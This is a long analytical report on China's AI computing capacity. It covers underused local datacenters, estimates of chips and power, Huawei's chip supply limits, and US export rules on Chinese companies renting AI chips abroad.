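Many of the small AI centers exist because local governments wanted them. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 mention AI in their latest five-year plans, according to Yicai research cited by 赛格大道. Authorities and companies put 458 AI computing projects out to tender in 2024. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a 1.5 billion yuan center.

In 赛格大道's account, the central government wants China to be self-sufficient in computing, but local officials can't easily show their superiors how they contributed to that goal. A datacenter is easier to show because it has a budget, a rack count and an opening ceremony. Officials therefore report investment, racks and petaflops, while companies look at the cost of a chip-hour, the reliability of the cluster and the cost of processing a million tokens. As a result, an official can meet every target with a datacenter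 that no company wants to use.

Financing adds to the problem. 心智观察所 points out that a state-owned investment company can list a datacenter as an asset, which can help it get bank loans and policy funding. 郭 compares the result to property development, in which local authorities finish the halls and wait for tenants. But renting out AI computing requires engineers who can adapt models to the chips and fix failures, and a landlord who provides only machines will lose customers to one who also provides that support.

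The race continued in 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, plans to spend 100 billion yuan by 2030 on a computing park on a barren island. At GDS's costs, that would pay for 5 GW of buildings, or about 0.4 GW if it also had to cover AI chips.

赛格大道 reports that at one AI park in western China, servers fill less than 20% of the racks in a new hall meant for 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The park as a whole uses less than half of its computing power and loses at least 10 million yuan a year.

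However, small centers can account for many stories of waste but little of the national total. One with 1,000 chips needs about 1.8 MW at the density of VNET's campus. Five hundred of that size would need 0.9 GW, less than 4% of the 24 GW that SemiAnalysis counts. Some of the 500 are much larger, but if vacancy is high across the market, much of the empty space must be in ordinary datacenters.

### Which centers are full

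Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost none of the cards (circuit boards carrying AI chips) in its cloud servers were idle. Alibaba has an obvious reason to say this, because it wants investors to support more spending, but second-hand prices support the claim that good chips are scarce. 郭 reports that the market has valued some high-end cards at 70% of their original price after five years of use.

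郭 also describes large differences between types of center:

| Type of center | Reported use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | Most have over 70% of racks filled, with servers 25–40% used |
| About 1,000 chips, leading projects | 60–85% |
| About 1,000 chips, most state-owned or western projects | 25–45% |
| Under 500 chips | No rate given; most lose money |

The first row seems to contradict Wu, since Alibaba runs some of the largest clusters, but the two may be based on different measures. A chip can be assigned to a customer all day and still do only 40% of the calculations it theoretically could, a rate the academy would consider good for training.

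Chip brands matter as well. Centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are nearly all full, according to 郭, and most of those with lesser-known brands are idle. To use an unfamiliar chip, customers would have to rewrite and test their software, and they may find few tools to help them. Adding up exaflops is therefore misleading. 郭 cites a forecast that China would need 2,576 exaflops of high-end AI computing in 2026. The official total passed that in September, but the shortage continues because not every exaflop is equally useful.

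Location is a weaker explanation. According to 郭, the west has 32.6% of China's AI computing but only an estimated 11% of demand. But Inner Mongolia normally counts as western, and its biggest customers are companies based elsewhere, so the gap is weak evidence that western centers can't find customers. 郭 also reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. Light could travel through 10,000 km of fiber and back in that time, much farther than any route within China needs to be. Most of the delay must come from indirect routes and network equipment, which carriers can improve.

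Small or remote centers can succeed if they have suitable customers. The academy reports that a center in Ningbo has had more than 80% of its capacity in use since it opened in 2023, and serves over 40 organizations. Another in Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei, was over 80% full within three months of launching, and supports services for tourism, schools and local government. The academy picked these as good examples, so they may not be typical.

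SemiAnalysis's position fits most of this evidence. Everlyn and colleagues write that neither high vacancy nor scarce chips have stopped AI datacenters from "being built and filled at a remarkable speed". VNET's low vacancy supports this, although its slow move-ins suggest that a "filled" datacenter can be leased well before it is running. The Galaxy campus that Tan and colleagues visited also had tenants from the start, unlike many local governments' centers.

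### Can old space be converted?

Old halls are more promising for running AI models than for training them. The academy says that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes a cluster of 10,000 chips. A center with about 100 petaflops, roughly 100 H100s, is enough to run a model or to adapt one with around 10 billion parameters to a particular business. Such a center needs only about 0.2 MW, which even a modest retail hall can supply.

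Retail halls in cities may have the best chance, because they are already close to users. The industry ministry wants computing within a millisecond of users in each metropolitan area, and 心智观察所 expects some AI centers to become local sites for running models. Their landlords would still have to install stronger cooling and find chips.

A remote AI center with the wrong chips is harder to save. Its building and power supply may be fine, but the owner has already spent most of the money on chips that few customers want and would have to pay for a second set to replace them.

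### What Beijing has done

The central government has tried to limit new construction and find customers for existing datacenters. It set a target of 60% rack occupancy, but operators can easily meet it by filling racks with idle servers. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* describes the target slightly differently, as getting 60% of datacenters online. A newer rule requiring national approval for large projects is stricter, but a county's 1,000-chip center is probably too small to need approval.

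Beijing is also steering construction toward the national hubs, which received more than 80% of new computing capacity in 2025, according to 赵's *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (2026). This may prevent some scattered building, but it can't guarantee customers for the centers in the hubs. Hohhot is part of one of the strongest hubs, yet 郑 and 牟's *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* (2026), an enthusiastic article about the city's computing industry, still lists utilization among the things Hohhot has to improve.

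The most ambitious plan is a national network that would send work to wherever chips are free. By October 2026 it had connected 578 pools of computing in all 31 mainland provinces, according to 郭. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, a brief online report, says that 1.45 million of the 2.45 million petaflops, about 59%, are on the national monitoring and scheduling platform. Connecting a center lets officials see its idle chips but doesn't create demand for them.

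Combining centers is easiest when they use the same chips. The academy reports that China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 km apart at over 95% of a single cluster's efficiency. But 郭 writes that efficiency drops sharply when a job is split between chips from different makers, and the idle centers use many brands.

Early sales are modest. The academy describes a platform, run by the city of Wuxi, that combines 20 computing centers with 3,555 petaflops. It had served 17 companies and sold 24 million yuan of computing, less than the western center with 1,000 chips spends on operations in a year. The Wuxi centers may have other customers, but the platform's sales alone couldn't support the centers.

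Governments also subsidize users. Sixth Tone reports that a new datacenter in Zhengzhou was giving local technology firms free computing vouchers. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is promoting affordable computing for small businesses. Vouchers can help firms try a service they would later pay for, but they can also raise the utilization figure by adding work that nobody would have bought.

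### If demand slowed

A slowdown might take a while to show up in vacancy figures, because customers have already signed for most of the space that GDS and VNET are building. Tenants would first move in more slowly and leave more racks empty. Vacancy would rise later, as landlords finished buildings without signed customers and old contracts ended. For example, if 6 GW of the country's 24 GW were vacant today (25%), and developers delivered the whole 20 GW dated pipeline but customers took only half of it, 16 GW out of 44 GW would be vacant (36%).

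The weakest centers would probably suffer first, as they did in 2025. Cloud companies with spare chips would rent more of them to outsiders, offering better software and more reliable clusters than a county-run center can. 赛格大道 warns that the local investment companies behind many of these centers are already heavily in debt, so further losses would add to local governments' financial problems.

Sixth Tone is more hopeful and compares the idle centers to the "dark fiber" of the early 2000s. American companies had laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, and by some estimates 85% to 95% of it was unused. The unused cable later gave companies like Google and Netflix cheap capacity to grow on. Chinese datacenters could do the same for startups in poorer regions.

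The comparison works for buildings and power lines, which last for decades. But at the costs used above, the building accounts for less than a tenth of the price of a working AI datacenter, and the chips could be obsolete before demand recovered. The high second-hand prices that 郭 reports depend on today's shortage, so owners couldn't count on them in a slump.

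## How much AI computing do these datacenters hold?

SemiAnalysis's 24 GW covers datacenters of every kind, including those that stream videos or store hospital records. When the model launched, Everlyn and colleagues planned to add a layer for AI capacity, but Tan and colleagues' description of the model in November still didn't include one. Other researchers' estimates suggest that AI chips account for about a fifth of the 24 GW, though anything from an eighth to a third is possible.

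The AI computing capacity of a gigawatt of datacenters depends on the chips. Epoch AI's figures for VNET's Ulanqab campus, which use Huawei chips, imply about 560 H100e per megawatt. *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite* (Mainenti, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis comparison in which Nvidia's chips were about 2.5 times as power-efficient as Huawei's. On those figures, a gigawatt would support about 560,000 H100e with Huawei chips and 1.4 million with Nvidia's. The gap is probably growing, since Nvidia claims its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much per megawatt as the previous generation.

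### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye published the most detailed public study of a Chinese AI site, Huawei's Horinger campus. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, so their shape doesn't reveal which ones hold AI chips. But satellite images showed far fewer cooling towers in the North zone than in the other two. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye ruled out the North zone. That left four buildings with dense cooling, and they used the cooling model to estimate a combined IT capacity of 286 MW.

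Three of the four were running by August. The fourth was apparently finished in September, and Epoch expects it to start up in December.

Epoch AI's directory gives lower figures for the same campus: 170 MW for the three running buildings and 216 MW for all four. This is apparently because it allows for empty racks. It applies the occupancy rate reported for the surrounding district, about 76%, and 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW.

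Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye estimated them from Huawei's sales. They assumed Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, and the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. At that estimate, the campus would have used about 11% of the 910Cs sold by the end of March, which is believable for one of Huawei's main sites.

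Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI datacenter, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or 12% at the top of the confidence interval. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, a Google site led the world with about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, so Horinger is roughly two years behind the frontier. It is still one of the largest in China. After a broad search of the country's main hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it: VNET's Ulanqab campus and another Huawei campus at Wuhu, in Anhui province.

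Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e, 74% more than today, and 351 MW in the first quarter of 2028, when one more building should open. The new building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, a little over half as much computing per megawatt as the existing ones.

The cause is the chip Epoch expects Huawei to install there, the Ascend 950DT, which has about half the arithmetic power of an H100. Huawei made the computing part of the 950 series smaller than the 910C's, probably because Chinese factories can make smaller pieces of silicon with fewer defects. The 950DT reads its memory faster than the 910C does, so it may perform better in practice than its H100e rating suggests.

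Colossus 2 is also due to expand. The computing capacity of the largest AI datacenter has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued until February 2028, the largest would have about 5 million H100e, and Horinger would have less than 3% of that. Horinger may not be China's largest by then, since Mainenti reports that Wuhu is due to have about 151,000 H100e by December 2027.

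### Counting the work

Nobody has studied every Chinese site this closely, so national estimates need another method. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how many chips China's AI services would need:

1. Running finished models takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously. Business customers who connect their software to AI models account for 50,000 of these, and recommendation systems such as Douyin's for 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses get 45,000, which is the least certain figure. Some 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000.
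2. Chips that serve users are busy only part of the time. At 55% use, the 237,000 become 431,000 installed.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. ChinaTalk started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added half for likely underreporting, and scaled up to about 20 organizations with several projects each. If training chips work four months a year at 80% use, this requires 128,000 of them.
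4. Together, these make a minimum of about 558,000 H100e.

The split between training and running models is plausible. Spread over a year, the training hours equal about 34,000 chips working nonstop, so running models takes seven times as much computing as training. Yicai cites a similar figure from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, eight times, for the first quarter of 2026.

At the density of VNET's campus, 558,000 H100e need about 1 GW, or 4% of SemiAnalysis's 24 GW. This is a minimum for the whole AI industry, not an estimate of AI's share of the capacity. It leaves out chips in storage, newly delivered or waiting for work, and it assumes that every chip is as power-efficient as VNET's. The minimum may also be too high, because some of the work runs on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It would fall to about 467,000 H100e if chips serving users were busy 70% of the time.

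Demand has also grown since April. In ChinaTalk's middle scenario, the computing needed to run models grows fivefold during 2026, which would raise the floor to about 2.3 million H100e, or 4 GW.

ChinaTalk also estimated the total stock at 2.8 million chips, by assuming that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at a given moment and dividing 558,000 by 20%. This counts some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes them. About 271,000 chips are working (237,000 running models and 34,000 training them), and dividing that number by 20% gives 1.4 million.

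### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk's companion article of the same title counted chips instead and also got about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The two authors didn't compare numbers until they had finished. But the close match is probably luck, given the double counting, and the demand-side article itself raised that possibility.

The count includes just over 1 million H100e in other countries. The rest, about 1.8 million, should be in Chinese buildings:

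- 904,000 from Chinese makers, more than three-quarters of it from Huawei
- about 460,000 from legal imports
- 452,000 from smuggled chips, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million

At VNET's density, 1.8 million H100e would need 3.2 GW. The real figure is probably higher, because many of these chips are weak but still use a fair amount of power. For example, China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. An H20 does arithmetic at 15% of an H100's speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100e, which would need 0.4 GW at VNET's density. But if each H20 and its share of the server draw a total of 700 watts, the H20s need about 1 GW.

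ChinaTalk's lists of legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to 4.4 million chips. At an average of 1 kilowatt each, these would need 4.4 GW, and smuggled chips would bring the total to about 5 GW, a fifth of the 24 GW. The 1-kilowatt average is a reasonable assumption, since Epoch's figures for VNET's campus imply about 1.4 kilowatts per 910C.

H100e is also a crude measure of what the chips can do, because it is based only on their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and doesn't account for memory or software. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running trained models because of its high memory bandwidth.

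Newer estimates are mostly higher. Around the end of April, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million overall. ChinaTalk's count of Huawei chips was also slightly out of date. It included 650,000 910C chips, while Cottier and Bye give sales of 907,000 by the end of March.

Official statistics provide another check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) treats the government's June 2025 figure of 788 exaflops as 16-bit computing power. If the government still counts the same way, its September 2026 figure of 2,592 exaflops equals about 2.6 million H100e, at one petaflop each.

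The highest recent estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organization. ServerNews reported in October that the institute puts China's total at 4.6 million H100e, with about 1 million in foreign clouds and about 3.6 million in China. The institute wants tighter export controls, and a high estimate of how many chips are getting through helps its case.

| Source | Date of estimate | H100e in China | Power at VNET's density | Share of 24 GW |
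|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, from demand (minimum) | April 2026 | 0.56 million | 1.0 GW | 4% |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | April 2026 | 1.8 million | 3.2 GW | 13% |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | About 2 million | 3.6 GW | 15% |
| Official total | September 2026 | 2.6 million | 4.6 GW | 19% |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 3.6 million | 6.4 GW | 27% |

The power column is probably too low in most rows, for the same reason as with the H20s, but some of these chips are still in boxes or have worn out. A reasonable guess is therefore that AI chips would use about a fifth of SemiAnalysis's capacity. The share of space designed for AI is larger, because it includes halls that don't have their chips yet.

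Most of the chips must be outside the few giant campuses, because VNET's campus and Horinger together have about 204,000 H100e, or 8% of the official total. Colossus 2 has computing power equal to more than 40% of the official total.

### Export rules and Chinese preferences

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, blocking Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were almost as powerful but had slower connections between chips. The US restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia then sold the much weaker H20 until April 2025.

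The rules have since loosened somewhat. According to ServerNews, the US government has considered license applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips since January 2026. Exporters must prove that the sales don't come at the expense of American buyers. Chinese customers must set up procedures to comply with the export rules, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the US.

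That hasn't restored Nvidia's business. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in May that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, presumably counting only official sales. In April, ChinaTalk described the H200 orders as unconfirmed and in "regulatory limbo".

Chinese policy also favors domestic chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the government's planned national network of AI datacenters would get at least 80% of its technology from Chinese suppliers. Companies selling AI services to the government or state-owned firms must meet domestic-technology requirements, according to Yicai. An H200 is therefore less useful to a cloud company with many such customers, even if Washington approves the sale.

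The rules could change again soon. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and said something in between was more likely.

### Why China can't make enough chips

赛格大道 estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its main advanced production line. Chinese customers want at least 4.2 million, so the shortfall is almost 40%.

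The account derives the 2.6 million from SMIC's output of 70,000 silicon wafers a month, or only about three AI chips per wafer. Huawei's newest chip uses two pieces of silicon, and a wafer has room for well over 100 of them, enough for more than 50 chips. Three is very low even if defects spoil many of the pieces, so most of the wafers probably go to other products, such as phone processors. Similarly, an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast found that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of pieces for Huawei's AI chips.

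Memory is a tighter limit. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck for Huawei, and estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 by drawing on several kinds of memory:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
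| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips would have Chinese-made HBM. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year, so it will depend much more on Chinese memory makers in 2027.

The 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The Institute for Progress, quoted by the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch's 880,000. Epoch and the Institute for Progress may be comparing the chips at different levels of numerical precision.

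Packaging is another problem. A finished processor sits on a substrate, a small layered board that connects it to the rest of the server. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports that Huawei, the chip designer Hygon and ByteDance are all competing for advanced substrates. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. This seems very high, since it is about half of the company's total capital spending budget for 2026, as reported in May.

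Sellers and buyers are both behaving as if chips were scarce. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The AI developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after launching its Kimi K3 model, to save computing for existing customers. Yicai reports that the cost of renting AI computing rose 30% to 40% in the first quarter.

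Buyers are also turning to smaller suppliers. In June, ByteDance was in talks to buy at least 50,000 chips from Iluvatar, mainly for running trained models. By ChinaTalk's count, that is almost as many as Iluvatar had shipped in total by mid-2025. But if the chips are no more powerful than Iluvatar's earlier ones, an order of 50,000 would add only about 9,000 H100e, a ninth of what Horinger has.

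### Chips or buildings?

For China as a whole, chip supply is a tighter limit than datacenter capacity. Filling 1 GW at VNET's density would take about 730,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei shipped only about 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025. Developers have delivery dates for 20 GW of capacity. Not all of that is for AI, but even the chips in the Institute for Progress's high forecast would fill only a small part of it. The institute expects China's total to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, including 2.8 million abroad. The 2.4 million added inside China would need about 4.3 GW.

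Weak chips also increase the demand for buildings. A company using chips that are 2.5 times less efficient needs 2.5 times as much power and cooling for the same computing. Chinese companies can afford this because buildings and electricity cost much less than chips. Export controls may therefore have made China's datacenters larger while limiting the computing inside them.

The main shortage differs from company to company. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek mainly lack good chips, but they also can't always find a large AI-ready campus when they want one. VNET, for example, has very little finished wholesale space left to lease. A county-run center with an unpopular brand of chip has enough chips and space but needs customers.

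In the United States, developers have worried more about power, labor and construction than about chips. Ontiveros and colleagues think chips could become the main shortage there in 2027, because so many buildings will be finished that year.

A large shipment of foreign chips wouldn't quickly make buildings the main limit in China. A million H200s, if the US approved them and China let companies buy them, would need about 1.4 GW at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 7% of the dated pipeline. Chinese memory production should improve. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then, Huawei's main problem would increasingly be the weak performance of each chip, and its customers would still need extra buildings and power to make up for it.

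## How much computing do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Chinese hyperscalers lease about 2 GW of datacenter capacity outside China. That figure follows from Everlyn and colleagues' forecast that overseas leasing will double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. ServerNews mistook the 4 GW for the current level. The forecast comes from SemiAnalysis's global model, so the 2 GW is not part of the 24 GW in China and should already be included in the totals for the regions where the datacenters are located.

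These foreign leases equal about 8% of China's domestic capacity. If developers finish all 20 GW of projects in China with scheduled delivery dates by 2029, the figure would be 9%, so SemiAnalysis expects the capacity Chinese companies lease abroad to grow only slightly faster than capacity at home.

### Leasing a building or renting the chips

A company that leases a building abroad usually fills it with its own servers, as ByteDance does in China. It can also rent chips by the hour from a cloud company that owns the servers, and use them remotely. The 4 GW forecast covers only leased space. According to Everlyn and colleagues, it leaves out hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Chinese hyperscalers rent from Western clouds.

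Those chips could add about 0.4 GW if there are 300,000 of them, or about 1.3 GW if there are 900,000. This assumes each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power.

Some arrangements are hard to classify. Southeast Asia has many "neoclouds", young cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. They lease halls, install Nvidia servers and give Chinese customers remote access. ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that one of them, Speedmatrix, rented 18 MW in Malaysia from the landlord DayOne. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix also ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at another landlord's site.

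If SemiAnalysis lists Speedmatrix as the tenant of such a hall, the 2 GW excludes that capacity even though a Chinese hyperscaler uses it. The hall's chips wouldn't be counted among those rented from Western clouds either. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain how it treats these leases in the free part of its launch report.

### Where the computing is

The best-known location is Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. Bianews reports that ByteDance is the main tenant of Bridge Data Centres there and also works with Singapore-based DayOne. 赛格大道 puts total investment in computing in Johor at $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing, and ByteDance's share at more than $2.1 billion. It is hard to tell from ByteDance's share how many megawatts it uses, because that sum would pay for only about 55 MW at Epoch AI's cost estimate for VNET's campus, which includes AI chips, but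 roughly ten times as much at Galaxy's cost for buildings alone.

Malaysia's datacenter boom is recent. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports 123.5 billion ringgit, very roughly $30 billion, for datacenters and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Chinese companies are also expanding elsewhere in the region. 赛格大道 names Alibaba, Tencent and the landlord GDS as investors in Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines, and Bianews reports that ByteDance has plans for Thailand and Australia.

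The largest foreign site with a published capacity is a 300 MW ByteDance project under construction at the port of Pecém in Brazil. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company is considering a larger second phase and looking for developers to build it. The two phases would total more than 600 MW. If ByteDance leases both and they open by 2029, they would account for about a third of the growth that SemiAnalysis forecasts.

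ByteDance leases datacenters from Green Mountain in Norway and works with Hyperco and DayOne in Finland. TikTok's American service runs in Oracle's datacenters in Texas. Bianews gives no capacities or opening dates for these sites.

### Which sites work for China?

The European sites and the Texas datacenters presumably serve mainly TikTok users in those regions. ByteDance would need them even if it could buy all the chips it wanted in China.

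It is less clear who would use the computing in Brazil. The port project can qualify for tax incentives by serving customers abroad, who could be TikTok users in neighboring countries or AI developers in Beijing. ByteDance has also held preliminary talks about a separate datacenter for Brazilian customers.

Johor is the most likely place for computing done for China, as the report about Alibaba suggests. Its distance from Beijing, about 4,500 km, is not a major obstacle to training or chatbots, since a signal could make the round trip in about 45 milliseconds.

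赛格大道 describes engineers who write code in China while their models run on chips in another country. Chinese developers especially want Nvidia chips for the first and longest stage of training, when reliability matters most. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy chief, accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia GB300 servers. The accusation is weak evidence about Moonshot, but 赛格大道 calls the use of foreign computing an open secret in the industry.

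This evidence is not enough to tell how much of the 2 GW serves foreign users and how much serves Chinese users. The split can also change within a single hall, since a cluster that serves TikTok by day could train a model at night.

### Why renting was legal

American export rules have long restricted who can receive advanced chips, but not who can use them remotely. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through a cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

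ByteDance had less freedom to install its own chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. ByteDance could lease a hall in Johor and fill it with ordinary servers, but to use restricted Nvidia chips it needed either a license or another company to own them, which gave neoclouds much of their business.

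The May guidance let genuine datacenter operators already using such chips continue until further notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*.

### Closing the gap

Congress tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government require licenses for remote use of controlled technology that poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House passes Remote Access Security Act*. In announcing the Senate version, Senator McCormick's office (2025) gave the example of a Chinese firm renting advanced chips in an overseas datacenter. A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would only let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to the news agency IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

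Chinese companies expected restrictions. On 12 November, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) cited a Reuters report that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing foreign capacity and that smaller AI developers were considering the same.

The Trump administration then acted without waiting for the Senate. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. A supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a datacenter that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. An operator that already has the chips also needs a license before it starts serving such customers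 on that scale. The Bureau will decide applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, which would draw roughly 1 MW. Speedmatrix's 18 MW could have powered about 17 times as many.

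A cluster just below the limit is still useful, since in about five months it could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. But an operator can't get around the rule simply by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to all "linked" datacenters together, meaning sites that share resources and balance their work over a network.

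Commercial recommendation systems are exempt, which helps ByteDance a lot because TikTok depends on them. Training a chatbot on the same chips would not be exempt.

The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need these licenses if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore still equip its own datacenter in Johor without a license, unless it is doing so to rent a large cluster to ByteDance.

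### How enforcement would work

Datacenter operators have to find out who their customers are and whether they have any Chinese owners, even indirect ones. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a neocloud that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

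BIS can also put companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The rule allows import restrictions and other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion, so host governments have a reason to help. Malaysia said within days that its datacenters must comply. It then advised operators not to serve seven blacklisted companies, including Speedmatrix's parent, Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

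The Megaspeed case shows how slow official enforcement can be. US officials suspect the Singapore company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The company wasn't blacklisted until November 2026. Landlords acted faster after the blacklisting, and within weeks DayOne had told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix.

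Remote use of servers is harder to police than shipments of them. An inspector can count the servers in a datacenter, but needs the operator's records to learn who is using them and whether they are used to recommend videos or train a model. A Chinese customer could also rent through a company registered elsewhere.

The rule may also face legal challenges. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, argues that existing US law doesn't clearly cover rented computing and that Congress should therefore act. Regulating the movement and use of the chips may avoid part of that problem, but Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier datacenter deals "contestable". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the details. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the US enforces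 the restrictions, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

### What foreign computing adds

Foreign capacity matters much more for AI than the 2 GW of leases suggests. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress both estimate Chinese companies' computing abroad at about 1 million H100e, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's Ulanqab campus. A count of domestic buildings alone misses this computing, which is 36% of ChinaTalk's total for these companies and 22% of the institute's higher total.

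The two measures of foreign capacity overlap, so they can't be added. Some of the million H100e must be in the leased 2 GW, some in neoclouds and some in Western clouds. A million H100s would need about 1.4 GW, and newer chips with the same computing power would need less. Even if all the chips were in leased buildings, some of the 2 GW would be left for ordinary servers and halls still waiting for equipment.

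SemiAnalysis made its 4 GW forecast two months before the rule, and the Institute for Progress's forecast of 2.8 million H100e abroad in 2027 also predates it. Both now look too high unless BIS grants many licenses or enforcement fails. SemiAnalysis's forecast, which covers leased space, is probably safer because TikTok will still need datacenters near its users.

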